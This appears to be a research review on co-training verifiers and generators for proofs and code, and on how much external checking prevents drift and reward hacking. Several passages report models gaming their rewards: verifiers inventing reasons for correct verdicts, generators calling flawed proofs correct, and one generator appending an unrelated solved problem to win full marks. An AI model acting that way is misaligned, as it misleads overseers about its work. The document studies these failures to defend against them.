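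A tester that is rewarded when code fails its tests can increase its reward by writing wrong tests. Code-A1 deals with this by running each test's input through a reference solution and replacing any wrong predicted output with the correct one. Half of the tester's reward is for validity and half for difficulty. Rewarding only validity led to trivial tests, and rewarding only difficulty made training unstable.

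The method relies heavily on the reference solution to correct the tests, because even the trained 7-billion-parameter tester wrote valid tests only about 37% of the time. Generators trained against these corrected tests scored slightly higher on average than those trained on human-written tests, at 56.95% against 56.23% for the smallest model and 70.72% against 70.37% for the largest. When the tester was not given the code, the smallest generator's average fell to 55.00%.

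*ATGen* (2025) trains a tester on programs that pass its current test but fail a trusted set of tests. *ExecCritic* (2026) rewards tests that separate correct software patches from incorrect ones, and it discards runs in which the test environment breaks instead of counting them as rejections. In *ACE* (2026), the tester writes only inputs, so it cannot introduce a wrong expected output. The system also runs trusted tests.

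### Co-training tests with ten labelled problems

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model can improve its programs and its tests together without trusted tests. The model writes eight programs and eight tests per problem, and the system runs every program on every test. The system then uses a fixed rule to select and reward programs whose results are consistent with each other, for example because many of them pass the same tests. A test earns a reward for passing a selected program and for failing copies of it with small bugs added.

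This worked to some extent, but the selection rule became less reliable as the model changed, which Fan and colleagues call selector drift. When they checked the selected programs against official tests, the share of wrong programs fluctuated and sometimes rose during training.

The remedy uses ten problems with trusted solutions and tests. Before each training step, the current model attempts these problems. The system then tries 80 settings of the selection rule and keeps the one that most often picks correct programs. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on code-writing benchmarks.

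| Training method | Labelled problems | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 34.7 |
| Generator only, rewarded by the model's own tests | None | 31.1 to 32.9 |
| Generator and tester, fixed selection rule | None | 35.1 to 39.8 |
| Same, with labelled problems added as training examples | 10 | 35.0 to 37.4 |
| Generator and tester, selection rule adjusted at each step | 10 | 42.2 |
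| Generator and tester, trusted labels throughout | All | 43.2 |

Ten labelled problems helped much more when used to adjust the selection rule than as ordinary training examples, probably because the rule affects the rewards on every problem. Adjusting the rule took only 2% of the training time. With one fixed rule, adding ten labelled problems lowered the score from 39.8 to 37.1, so a few points of any difference may be due to chance. But the adjusted rule had the best average on all three models Fan and colleagues tried.

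The table also shows that the generator ended up worse than it started when the tester was left untrained, probably because weak tests accepted too many wrong programs. These experiments ran for 150 steps on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so they did not test for slower drift.

### What neither checker reaches

A proof can pass Lean and still be hard to follow or full of true but irrelevant steps, and a program can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain. Cao and He note that refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and writing documentation have no ready-made test.

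Developers can sometimes turn part of such a standard into a mechanical check. In the linear algebra course, a proof that skipped important steps was unacceptable even if it was valid. Guo and colleagues therefore linked a library of small theorems to the grading rubric, and LeanSide gives a warning when a student's step needs more than one of these theorems. People still had to decide which steps mattered in each problem.

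Mechanical checkers also cannot decide whether a problem is worth solving. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), one model inserts bugs into programs and another learns to fix them. Tests can confirm that a bug changes what a program does, but not that a person would write it. The fixer improved at first and then got worse, especially on bugs made by people, while it kept training on increasingly artificial ones. The paper proposes mixing real bugs into training, which anchors the choice of problems as well as the labels.

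### Whether the training carries over

There is good evidence that labels from a formal checker can improve a verifier's judgment of ordinary mathematical prose. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues never showed their verifier any Lean, yet it got better at grading olympiad proofs that people had marked. FoVer, an earlier system they cite, trains verifiers on formal reasoning and tests them on natural language. In their own experiment the training text was already prose, so it differed less from the test text than in FoVer.

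There is less evidence from outside mathematics. *Critique-Coder* (2025) combines ordinary training on code with rewards for judging code correctly, and the resulting model also improved on logical reasoning tasks that involve no programming. But these tasks test problem solving, and a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at verifying solutions.

It is an open question whether practice on checkable errors makes a verifier better at judging clarity or relevance. It could make the verifier worse if it learns to consider only validity. A developer could test this for clarity by having people rate a set of valid proofs and measuring how well the verifier's ratings agree with theirs before and after training.

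## Checking the verifier's written criticisms

No test suite or proof assistant can confirm a verifier's explanation of what is wrong with a proof in ordinary English. As the logarithm example from *RL Tango* showed, a verifier rewarded only for its verdict can earn full marks with a false explanation. Shao and colleagues noticed this loophole in their own first verifier, whose reward for accuracy was

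R_score = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

When most proofs are flawed, a verifier can do well by guessing a low score and then making up a reason for it.

Even strong models often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians mark the errors in 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, then had 11 language models judge the same proofs. The best verifier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected 70.6% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.8% for reasons that matched the experts', so about a fifth of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. Requiring matching reasons lowered the models' rates by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

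### Meta-verification step by step

The remedy in DeepSeekMath-V2 is meta-verification, introduced earlier as one kind of anchor. Shao and colleagues built it in five steps.

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had a model write and revise solutions. Mathematicians scored a random sample of these proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. They trained a first verifier to predict the scores.
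3. Mathematicians read this verifier's criticisms and rated them, also as 0, 0.5 or 1.
4. They trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings from the problem, the proof and the criticism.
5. They trained the verifier further with a reward that includes the meta-verifier's rating:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. R_meta is 0 if every reported error is false, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are real and the wording and score are also right. Because the reward is a product, an accurate score cannot make up for a false explanation. The table shows the rewards for a proof whose correct score is 0.

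| Verifier's criticism | Score given | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the real error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The real error and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only an invented error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row has an R_meta of 1 because the meta-verifier is instructed to accept any criticism that reports no errors, even if the proof has obvious ones. Meta-verification therefore catches invented errors but not missed ones. Only R_score can penalise a missed error, and only if the proof's label is right.

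On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The unchanged accuracy suggests that the verifier didn't raise its rating just by reporting fewer errors. However, the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the rise could therefore come from exploiting the meta-verifier, and only new ratings by experts would show how much.

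### Rewarding the generator for admitting errors

When Shao and colleagues asked their generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore added a reward for honest self-assessment:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self)

R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_self is high if the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the errors it admits are real. Some possible outcomes are:

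| Proof | Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flawed, and the verifier finds the flaw | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Flawed, and the verifier finds the flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, but the verifier misses the flaw | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Flawed, but the verifier misses the flaw | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Admitting the flaw raises the generator's reward in the second and third rows but lowers it by 0.24 in the last two, because the reward compares the generator's self-assessment with the verifier's score and not with the truth. The scheme therefore trains the generator to be as strict as the verifier and to share its blind spots.

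### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improves, the verifier needs labels for the generator's new proofs. Mathematicians labeled these proofs at first, using several of the verifier's criticisms to speed up the work. Shao and colleagues then automated the process with a rule with three settings, n, m and k.

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports an error, the model makes m meta-checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
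3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no reported error survives the meta-checks, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the proof is discarded or goes to an expert.

Repeating the analysis makes it more likely that at least one run finds a real flaw. If each run finds it with probability 0.3, at least one of eight does so with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94. Repeating the meta-check filters out invented flaws. If each meta-check wrongly confirms a false flaw with probability 0.2, at least three of five do so with probability about 0.06.

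As an example of the full rule, suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2. Suppose also that a meta-check confirms a real flaw with probability 0.8, an analysis of a sound proof reports a nonexistent flaw with probability 0.3, and all analyses that report a flaw give the same score. If all errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Proof | Labelled flawed | Discarded or sent to an expert | Labelled correct |
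|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| Sound | 1% | 12% | 87% |

With k at 1, the rule would discard no proofs, but it would label 13% of sound proofs as flawed. With a higher k, it would mislabel fewer sound proofs but leave more proofs unlabeled. It would still label 7% of flawed proofs as correct, because no reported flaw in those proofs passed the meta-checks.

### When every copy misses the same flaw

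These figures assume that the analyses are independent, which is doubtful for repeated samples from one model. A verifier that finds 30% of flaws might have a 30% chance of finding each one, or it might always find the same 30% and never find the rest. Eight analyses would find 94% of flaws in the first case but still only 30% in the second. In the second case, the rule would label the remaining 70% of flawed proofs correct, however large n was.

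Real verifiers fall between these extremes. Kong and colleagues built a verifier that accepts a proof only if eight separate passes all accept it. On 94 held-out proofs, one pass rejected 77% of the flawed ones, and the eight together rejected 85%. Most of the flawed proofs that one pass missed therefore also got past the other seven. If the passes had been independent, fewer than one flawed proof in 100,000 would have got past all eight.

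More votes do not necessarily help either. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a model judge each solution many times and rejected those with enough negative votes, setting the threshold to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. When they increased the number of votes from 16 to 64, the share of invalid solutions rejected fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on one set of competition problems and stayed at 35.6% on a set of research problems. Extra votes give a more precise estimate of how likely the model is to reject a solution, but they don't change that likelihood.

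Shared blind spots are especially harmful in an automatic labelling rule. If every analysis misses a flaw, the rule labels the proof 1, and the verifier trains on it as an example of sound work. The rule can't detect the error because the analyses agree.

### Where the outside truth comes from

In DeepSeekMath-V2, experts provided external ground truth early in training by scoring proofs and rating criticisms. All new labels in the last two training rounds were automatic, so experts affected those rounds only through what the models had already learned and any old expert labels still in the training data. Those old labels cover proofs from an earlier generator, which may contain different errors from the later generator's proofs.

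Even some of the human labels depended partly on the verifier. An expert who starts from a list of suspected errors can dismiss the false ones quickly, but may not search as hard for errors that aren't on it.

Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments". This is evidence that the rule was not badly wrong on the proofs they checked. But they do not report the number of proofs in that sample, how often the labels agreed with the experts, or whether the disagreements were mostly flawed proofs labeled correct. Even when overall agreement is high, many of the proofs labeled correct can be flawed. Suppose experts check 100 proofs, of which the rule labels 80 flawed and 20 correct. If the experts agree that all 80 are flawed but also find flaws in 5 of the 20, the rule agrees with them 95% of the time, yet a quarter of the proofs it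 labels correct are flawed.

The competition results are stronger evidence, because mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three contests, including 11 of 12 on the 2024 Putnam, a hard undergraduate competition. Each of those 20 proofs had passed all 64 verification attempts, which shows that the verifier accepts correct proofs. Only the other four problems test whether it rejects wrong ones, and on those the model usually identified the real faults in its own work. Four problems are too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

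In a separate comparison, DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored models from OpenAI and Google on 91 problems. This is weaker evidence about drift because the grader was the system's own final verifier, and the generator had been trained to score well with it.

### Does checking criticisms improve the verifier?

Kong and colleagues provide the best evidence in favour. They trained two versions of a 35-billion-parameter verifier, rewarding one only for correct verdicts and the other also for reasons that agreed with the experts'. The second version rejected 72.1% of flawed proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. Rewarding good reasons therefore improved the verdicts too, although with 94 test proofs the gap could partly be chance.

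Their meta-verifier has an easier task than the one in DeepSeekMath-V2. It receives the experts' own analysis of each proof, so it only has to compare two texts, and its ratings agreed with human ratings 96.7% of the time. It also uses the experts' analysis to penalise the verifier for missing errors. However, this approach requires an expert to analyse every training proof, and the project needed about 2,000 such annotations.

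Wu and Raghunathan got a less encouraging result when they added a reward for the quality of a verifier's criticisms. The extra reward had little effect on how many problems the generator solved after revising its work. They trained this verifier as a comparison for their own method, in which a verifier learns from a copy of itself that sees the reference solution. GPT-5.2 graded the criticisms because they did not have access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier.

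The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Shao and colleagues | Wu and Raghunathan |
|---|---|---|
| Grader of the criticisms | A model trained on experts' ratings | GPT-5.2 as a substitute |
| Verifier | A large DeepSeek model | Qwen3-8B |
| Task | Scoring competition proofs | Problems the generator rarely or never solved |
| Measure of success | The grader's own ratings | Correct final answers after revision |

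One possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 is not a good enough grader. In Kong and colleagues' test, it rejected flawed proofs for the right reasons only 50.8% of the time, though the test required finding errors, which is harder than checking a reported one. Another is that a reward can only strengthen criticisms the verifier already writes occasionally. If Qwen3-8B almost never finds the real flaw in a solution to a very hard problem, penalising the flaws it invents leaves it with few criticisms to make. A reference solution helps because it shows the verifier what it missed.

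Both results could also hold at once, because a criticism can become more truthful without becoming more useful to the generator. Shao and colleagues measured only truthfulness.

### One model as verifier, critic and editor

Some systems check criticisms without outside labels. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested a procedure they call meta-critique. A model marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, criticises its own marking, and then merges the two into a revised version. They used the results to train a smaller verifier, and compared meta-critique with other ways of producing the training labels. Scores are from ProcessBench, the error-locating test mentioned earlier.

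| Source of the training labels | Verifier that gives marks only | Verifier that also explains |
|---|---|---|
| One marking | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One marking with meta-critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Majority vote on the verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Majority vote on the verdict, then meta-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Majority vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One marking by a model that sees the answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |

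In meta-critique, a model criticises its own criticism, which can remove sound objections as well as false ones. Meta-critique improved on a single marking, but less than voting on each step did. The comparison was tilted toward voting, which used 16 markings, while meta-critique needed only three calls to the model. Still, adding meta-critique to a majority vote barely helped one kind of verifier and made the other worse.

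The researchers also marked 788 steps themselves without seeing the labels. Step-level voting matched their marks on 89% of the steps, and a single marking matched on 76%. They report no such figure for meta-critique, so the evidence that it helps comes from the ProcessBench scores.

Rahman and colleagues then froze the verifier trained on step-level votes and used it to reward a generator. With the version that explains its marks, the generator averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, against 43.9% with an answer key. But this gain depended on strict format rules. Without them, the generator learned to append an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The verifier judged the appended problem and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Cleaner labels had not removed this weakness, because the solutions used to train the verifier contained no such trick.

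### Invented bugs in CriticGPT

Concern about invented errors predates co-trained verifiers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes comments on code to help human reviewers. They had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Contractors then rated several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers used these ratings to train a reward model for the critic.

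The inserted bugs were an anchor because a rater who knows where a bug is can easily see whether a critique found it. Raters also agreed with one another more when they had a description of the bug. Critics trained only on unaltered programs performed much worse. The method's weakness is that inserted bugs differ from the mistakes a model makes naturally.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent about 50 minutes on each program. But it also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. The two tendencies went together, since a critique with more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues therefore had the model write many candidate critiques and chose among them with

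reward model's score + c × number of passages criticised

A higher value of c gives longer critiques that catch more real bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. They did not know which balance between the two would be best for training a generator.

Contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, mostly by deleting some of them. The edited reviews contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own and caught about as many real ones, so the contractors acted as the meta-verifier. Even so, McAleese and colleagues describe the rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints as "still quite high", and leave open whether a further level of checking by models would help.

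### Who checks the checker?

If a verifier needs a meta-verifier, the meta-verifier would seem to need its own checker, and so on. The usual reply is that checking gets easier at each level, so errors shrink at higher levels. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) hypothesises that criticising a criticism is easier than writing the criticism itself, and reports supporting evidence from experiments with people and models.

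Nie and colleagues tested the first of these levels with a single model, gpt-oss-120b. It judged whole solutions to research problems in one condition, and whether a specific reported error was real and serious in the other. It ranked a randomly chosen pair correctly with probability 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for reported errors. The two tasks use different items, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large.

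They then built a two-part verifier, OSVerify. The first part searches for possible errors in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller pieces of it, and the second checks each reported error 16 times. While wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions, OSVerify rejected 70.4% of invalid competition solutions, compared with 38.4% for voting on whole solutions. Training the second part raised OSVerify's rate to 89.6%. On the research problems, voting rejected 35.9% of invalid solutions, OSVerify rejected 58.0%, and the trained version rejected 62.3%.

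The reply to the regress works only for errors that someone has reported. A model can check the claim "step 3 divides by zero" by looking at one step. To check the claim "this proof has no errors", it has to search the whole proof again, which is the original task, and adding levels of checking does not make that easier. On a third set of problems, Nie and colleagues found that training the second part, which confirms reported errors, brought no improvement because it already confirmed nearly every real error the first part had found. The remaining invalid solutions got through because the first part had missed their errors.

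A more varied search can reduce such misses. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify, running on a stronger model, found a mistake in a draft number theory paper that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had overlooked. But a developer needs proofs whose errors have been identified independently to measure how many errors a search still misses.

### Ending the regress

The chain of checkers can stop when a criticism comes with evidence that settles whether it is correct. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires each criticism to include a "witness", such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction within the answer, that a checker with a limited budget can evaluate.

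One problem in a benchmark that Nie and colleagues used involves a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. One solution claimed that every cut inside the large rectangle must run all the way across it. A square with one rectangle across its top half and two squares side by side below refutes this. The cut between the lower squares stops at the centre, and only two of the rectangles have a corner there. Anyone can check this with a drawing, without understanding the rest of the proof. Experts had labelled the solution valid. Nie and colleagues re-examined all 42 solutions with that label and found that five were invalid, so a witness can also be used to correct the experts.

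Some real errors have no short witness. A proof may skip an important step without stating anything false, and deciding whether the omission is serious takes judgment. The chain of checks on these criticisms has to end with human ratings, as it did in the early rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2.

Developers can also label many criticisms without having an expert read each one. If a solution is known to be correct, any criticism that claims a fatal error in it is false. Nie and colleagues used this rule to obtain 903 false criticisms for training. If a developer has deliberately inserted an error, as in CriticGPT, a criticism that identifies it is true. Together, these methods give a meta-verifier examples of both true and false criticisms.

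Criticisms of naturally wrong solutions need more care, since some of them may be false. Nie and colleagues gave a model the reference answer and kept a criticism as true only if at least three of five checks confirmed it. This raised the rejection rate for invalid solutions by 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points on three benchmarks, compared with treating every criticism of a wrong solution as true. Unlike the n, m, k rule, this method checks each criticism against something outside the model, the reference answer.

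## How much external checking is enough

In an experiment with simple arithmetic, Wang found that checking 5% of a generator's responses worked as well as checking all of them, as long as the training algorithm gave the checked responses the right weight. Other researchers have matched full supervision with about 10% of the labels. Neither figure can safely be assumed to hold for other tasks.

### Checking 5% of responses in an arithmetic task

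Wang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on problems with one to three additions, subtractions or multiplications. Each prompt also included an answer from a "classmate", which was right 30% of the time. A program could check the model's final answer, and Wang counted each use of it as a costly outside check.

A proxy score stood in for a flawed verifier. Half of the score came from a classifier's estimate of whether the response was correct. The other half was a deliberate flaw, a bonus for giving the classmate's answer. A generator that always copied the classmate would therefore score at least 0.5 while being right only 30% of the time.

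Each run used 25,600 responses, and the table gives averages over three runs.

| Reward | Responses checked | Final accuracy | Gives the classmate's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | None | 31.8% | 99.7% |
| Proxy only, with a tenfold penalty for moving away from the starting model | None | 79.8% | 42.2% |
| Proxy, replaced by the truth where checked | 5% | 32.0% | 99.3% |
| Proxy, replaced by the truth where checked | 20% | 44.8% | 85.3% |
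| Proxy with a weighted correction | 5% | 96.5% | 32.2% |
| Recalibrated proxy with a weighted correction | 5% | 98.1% | 31.4% |
| Weighted truth, no proxy | 5% | 97.5% | 31.7% |
| Truth | 100% | 98.2% | 31.5% |

With the proxy alone, accuracy peaked at 81.8% and then collapsed. In two of the three runs, no later checkpoint beat the untrained model. Replacing the proxy with ground truth on 5% of responses made almost no difference.

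The 5% figure leaves out the 4,096 labelled responses on which Wang had trained the proxy's classifier. With these included, the run with the recalibrated proxy used 5,384 labels, or 21% of the number of training responses. However, the version without a proxy needed none of these extra labels and still reached 97.5% with 1,288 checks, so a small number of checks was enough for this task.

The task was also easy to protect. The model could already solve most of the problems before training, and random checks were bound to find the flaw because it affected every prompt.

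### Why checked responses need extra weight

Suppose the proxy gives a wrong answer a score of 0.9 and the developer checks 5% of such answers at random. Under plain substitution, a checked answer receives 0 and an unchecked one receives 0.9, so the average reward is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, only 5% less than with no checking. Checking 20% would lower the average only to 0.72.

To remove the rest, each check has to stand in for the similar responses that nobody checked. Let g be the proxy's score, Y the truth (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and p the checking rate. The proxy's error on a response is Y − g. The developer sees this error on only a share p of responses, so each observed error should count 1/p times:

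reward = g + (V/p)(Y − g)

Here V is 1 if the developer checks the response and 0 otherwise. V/p is 1 on average, so the average reward is g + (Y − g) = Y, however bad the proxy is. In the example, the wrong answer still earns 0.9 when unchecked, but 0.9 + 20 × (0 − 0.9) = −17.1 when checked. The average is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × (−17.1) = 0, the correct reward for a wrong answer.

This correction does not work properly with the usual GRPO formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of eight, that division limits the magnitude of any advantage to √7, or about 2.65, so a reward of −17.1 loses most of its effect. Wang used a simpler algorithm that compares each reward with the average of the other responses to the same prompt, without dividing by the standard deviation.

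For example, suppose four of eight responses copy a wrong answer and score 0.9, while the four correct ones score 0.4. With a 5% checking rate, about two-thirds of such groups contain no checked response, and in those groups GRPO gives each copied answer an advantage of +1. Averaged over all possible choices of which responses are checked, a copied answer's advantage is about +0.5, so training would favour copying. Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, the average advantage is −0.57. Clipping very large rewards would cause a similar problem.

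### The noise from rare checks

The weighted reward is right on average but can be very noisy. V has a variance of p(1 − p), and the formula multiplies V by (Y − g)/p, so the variance of the reward is

(1/p − 1)(Y − g)²

The table gives the square root of this, the standard deviation, for a wrong answer.

| Proxy's score for the wrong answer | 5% checked | 20% checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
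| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The true rewards for a correct and a wrong answer differ by only 1, so when checks are rare and the proxy is poor, the generator needs many responses to learn which is better. Cutting the checking rate from 5% to 2.5% roughly doubles the variance, while halving the proxy's error cuts the variance to a quarter.

In Wang's experiment, the noise slowed learning. At a 5% checking rate, accuracy averaged over the whole run was 90.1% without a proxy, 93.8% with the flawed proxy and 94.9% with the recalibrated one, compared with 96.7% when every response was checked. The flawed proxy, which ruined training when used alone, therefore sped up learning once the checks corrected it. Raising the checking rate to 20% without a proxy brought the average to 93.6%, still below the recalibrated proxy's 94.9%, with about the same total number of labels.

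The formula assumes that the outside check is always right. If the check mislabels correct and incorrect responses with the same known probability η, Wang replaces Y with (label − η)/(1 − 2η). With η = 0.1, a label of 1 becomes 1.125 and a label of 0 becomes −0.125, so the expected value is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. When the error rates for correct and incorrect responses differ, the same reasoning gives (label − FPR)/J, where J is the index introduced earlier. Both corrections add noise, and neither helps if the generator can learn to cause the errors.

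### Using labels to decide which pseudo-labels to trust

A developer can label a fixed set of problems instead of checking random responses throughout training, and then use the labeled problems to choose among pseudo-labels for the rest. *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing how the generator's answers to different problems change during training.

1. The generator trains on the labelled problems alone for several passes. It also samples eight answers to each unlabelled problem, without learning from them.
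2. For each labelled problem, the algorithm records the share of correct answers after each pass. For each unlabelled problem, it records the share that match the majority answer.
3. It compares each unlabelled problem's record with the average record of the labelled problems.
4. It keeps the 10% of unlabelled problems with the most similar records, plus any above a fixed similarity threshold, and trains on their majority answers as well.
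5. It adds the records of these problems to the trusted average and repeats the comparison after the next pass.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| 45,000 unlabelled, best of four methods | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, using every majority answer | 39.2% |
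| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, with TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, with TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5% |

Yang and colleagues describe the 4,000 labels as 10% of the full set, but they are 25% of the 16,000 problems that this run used. Most of the improvement came from the labels alone, and TraPO added 2.5 points. Repetition may explain part of the match with full supervision. The researchers note that many passes over a small, well-chosen set can work better than fewer passes over a large one.

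Agreement also rises when a generator becomes confident in a wrong answer, so these records cannot fully separate good pseudo-labels from bad ones. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group of researchers, reports that 81.8% of the pseudo-labels TraPO selected were correct, but that TraPO kept only 12.3% of the correct ones available.

GeoMin instead uses the generator's internal activations. As the generator trains on labelled problems, the activations at the end of correct and wrong solutions come to point in different directions. The algorithm fits one distribution of directions to each group. For an unlabelled problem, it accepts the majority answer if the solutions that reach it resemble known correct solutions and the other solutions resemble known wrong ones. To keep the distributions current as the generator changes, it updates them at every step with new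 solutions to the labelled problems. Of the pseudo-labels it selected, 89.5% were correct, and it kept 88.5% of all the correct ones.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on difficult mathematics problems. With 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels, GeoMin averaged 44.2%, 46.9%, 47.9% and 48.4% on six tests. Full supervision averaged 46.7%.

GeoMin also triples the weight of problems on which the activations of correct and wrong solutions are hard to tell apart. This probably helped, so the result does not show that pseudo-labels are better than true ones. Leaving out the stage with unlabelled problems lowered the result by only 1.7 points, which still left it within about half a point of full supervision.

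A test on a business task suggests that filtering can be essential. In *DE-Venus*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the right range for a loan applicant's credit limit, using 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases. With the score from labelled cases alone set at 100, TraPO reached 111 and GeoMin 114, but training on every majority answer as an unfiltered pseudo-label reached only 97.

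### Why no percentage works everywhere

TraPO matched full supervision with about 10% of the labels in its original test, but it was 2.9 points short when Zhu and colleagues ran it on another model and harder problems. Results also vary widely at the same percentage within a single study. Yang and colleagues varied both the number of problems and the share that was labelled, and their results can be arranged by the number of labels.

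| Number of labels | 12.5% of problems labelled | 25% labelled | 50% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 39.7 | | |
| 250 | 40.7 | 40.6 | |
| 500 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 39.1 |
| 1,000 | | 42.6 | 41.5 |
| 2,000 | 44.1 | | 43.8 |
| 4,000 | | 45.6 | |
| 8,000 | | | 45.9 |

With 25% of the problems labelled, accuracy ranged from 40.6% to 45.6%, depending on the amount of data. For the same number of labels, accuracy was usually higher when they made up a smaller share of the problems, because the generator had more unlabelled problems to learn from. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

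For random checks, the number of checks matters more than the percentage of responses checked. When the checking rate p is small, the variance of the average reward over n similar responses is about (Y − g)²/(pn), where pn is the number of checks. Checking 1,280 responses therefore gives almost the same precision whether they are 5% of 25,600 or 0.5% of 256,000. In a run of 1,000 responses, 5% would be only 50 checks. A program can do 1,280 checks in very little time, but an expert would need 32 forty-hour weeks at one hour per proof.

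The number of checks needed also depends on what they are for. Wang used them to choose the best of the nine checkpoints saved in each run. With 64 checks, the chosen checkpoint was on average about 3 percentage points less accurate than the best one, compared with 13 points when the proxy chose. Picking a good checkpoint therefore took far fewer checks than training did.

The number of checks needed grows with the square of the proxy's error. To estimate the average reward for one kind of response with a standard error of 0.05, a developer needs about 324 checks if the proxy is off by 0.9, but only 36 if it is off by 0.3.

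External checks also have to be recent, because the generator changes during training. If it changes noticeably every 20 steps and writes 128 responses per step, checking 5% of them gives only 128 checks on each version.

Wang proves a bound that shows why older labels become less useful. If a developer trains on the proxy alone, the result is worse than the best generator within the same distance of the starting one by at most

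2σ√C

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy's errors on the starting generator's responses, and C limits how far training can move the generator (measured by the chi-squared divergence). A trick that appears in 1% of the starting responses has little effect on σ. But if the generator comes to use it every time, C has to be at least 99 and the bound guarantees almost nothing. A proxy can therefore look accurate on the starting generator's responses and still be dangerous to train on.

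**Coverage of the exploited cases.** In the arithmetic task, the classmate was wrong in 70% of prompts, so about 900 of the 1,288 checks fell on prompts where copying was a mistake. If a trick worked on only one prompt in 1,000, the same number of checks would include about one such prompt. If the developer never checks some kind of task, p is zero for that kind and no weight can correct the reward. Directing more checks to suspicious responses can help, as the next section describes, but every response still needs some chance of being checked.

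Labels can be useful outside their own subject, though. When Yang and colleagues combined 1,000 labelled mathematics problems with 1,000 unlabelled problems from other subjects, TraPO averaged 56.9% on three general reasoning tests. Labelling all 2,000 problems gave 57.8%, and using only the 1,000 labelled mathematics problems gave 52.1%. This experiment did not include a flaw that the generator could exploit in the unlabelled subjects.

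How much checking is enough depends partly on what each check reveals, and in some tasks even checking every outcome is not enough. Wang had a half-billion-parameter model read a log of 16 sensor readings and answer yes or no. The right answer depended on a combination of hidden facts. A separate reading indicated each fact and was 90% reliable. When there were two or three facts, training on fully checked outcomes failed in all five versions of the task tested. The model succeeded in eight of ten versions when only 10% of cases had their outcomes checked and 25% had their hidden facts revealed for training.

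An outcome label shows only whether the combined answer is right, so the model has to learn all the relevant facts at once. Labels for each fact let it learn them one by one. Labels on individual steps may help a verifier for a similar reason.

The no-anchor result described earlier shows that some tasks need outside checks, but not how many.

### Applying these results to a co-trained verifier

These experiments train only a generator. Wang's proxy is fixed, except in the version that adjusts its scores using earlier checks. TraPO has no verifier, and GeoMin fits statistics to activations instead of training a model to judge solutions. The 5% and 10% figures are therefore not direct evidence about joint drift. ZeroCoder, which uses ten labelled problems, is closer to direct evidence because it trains both its tester and its generator.

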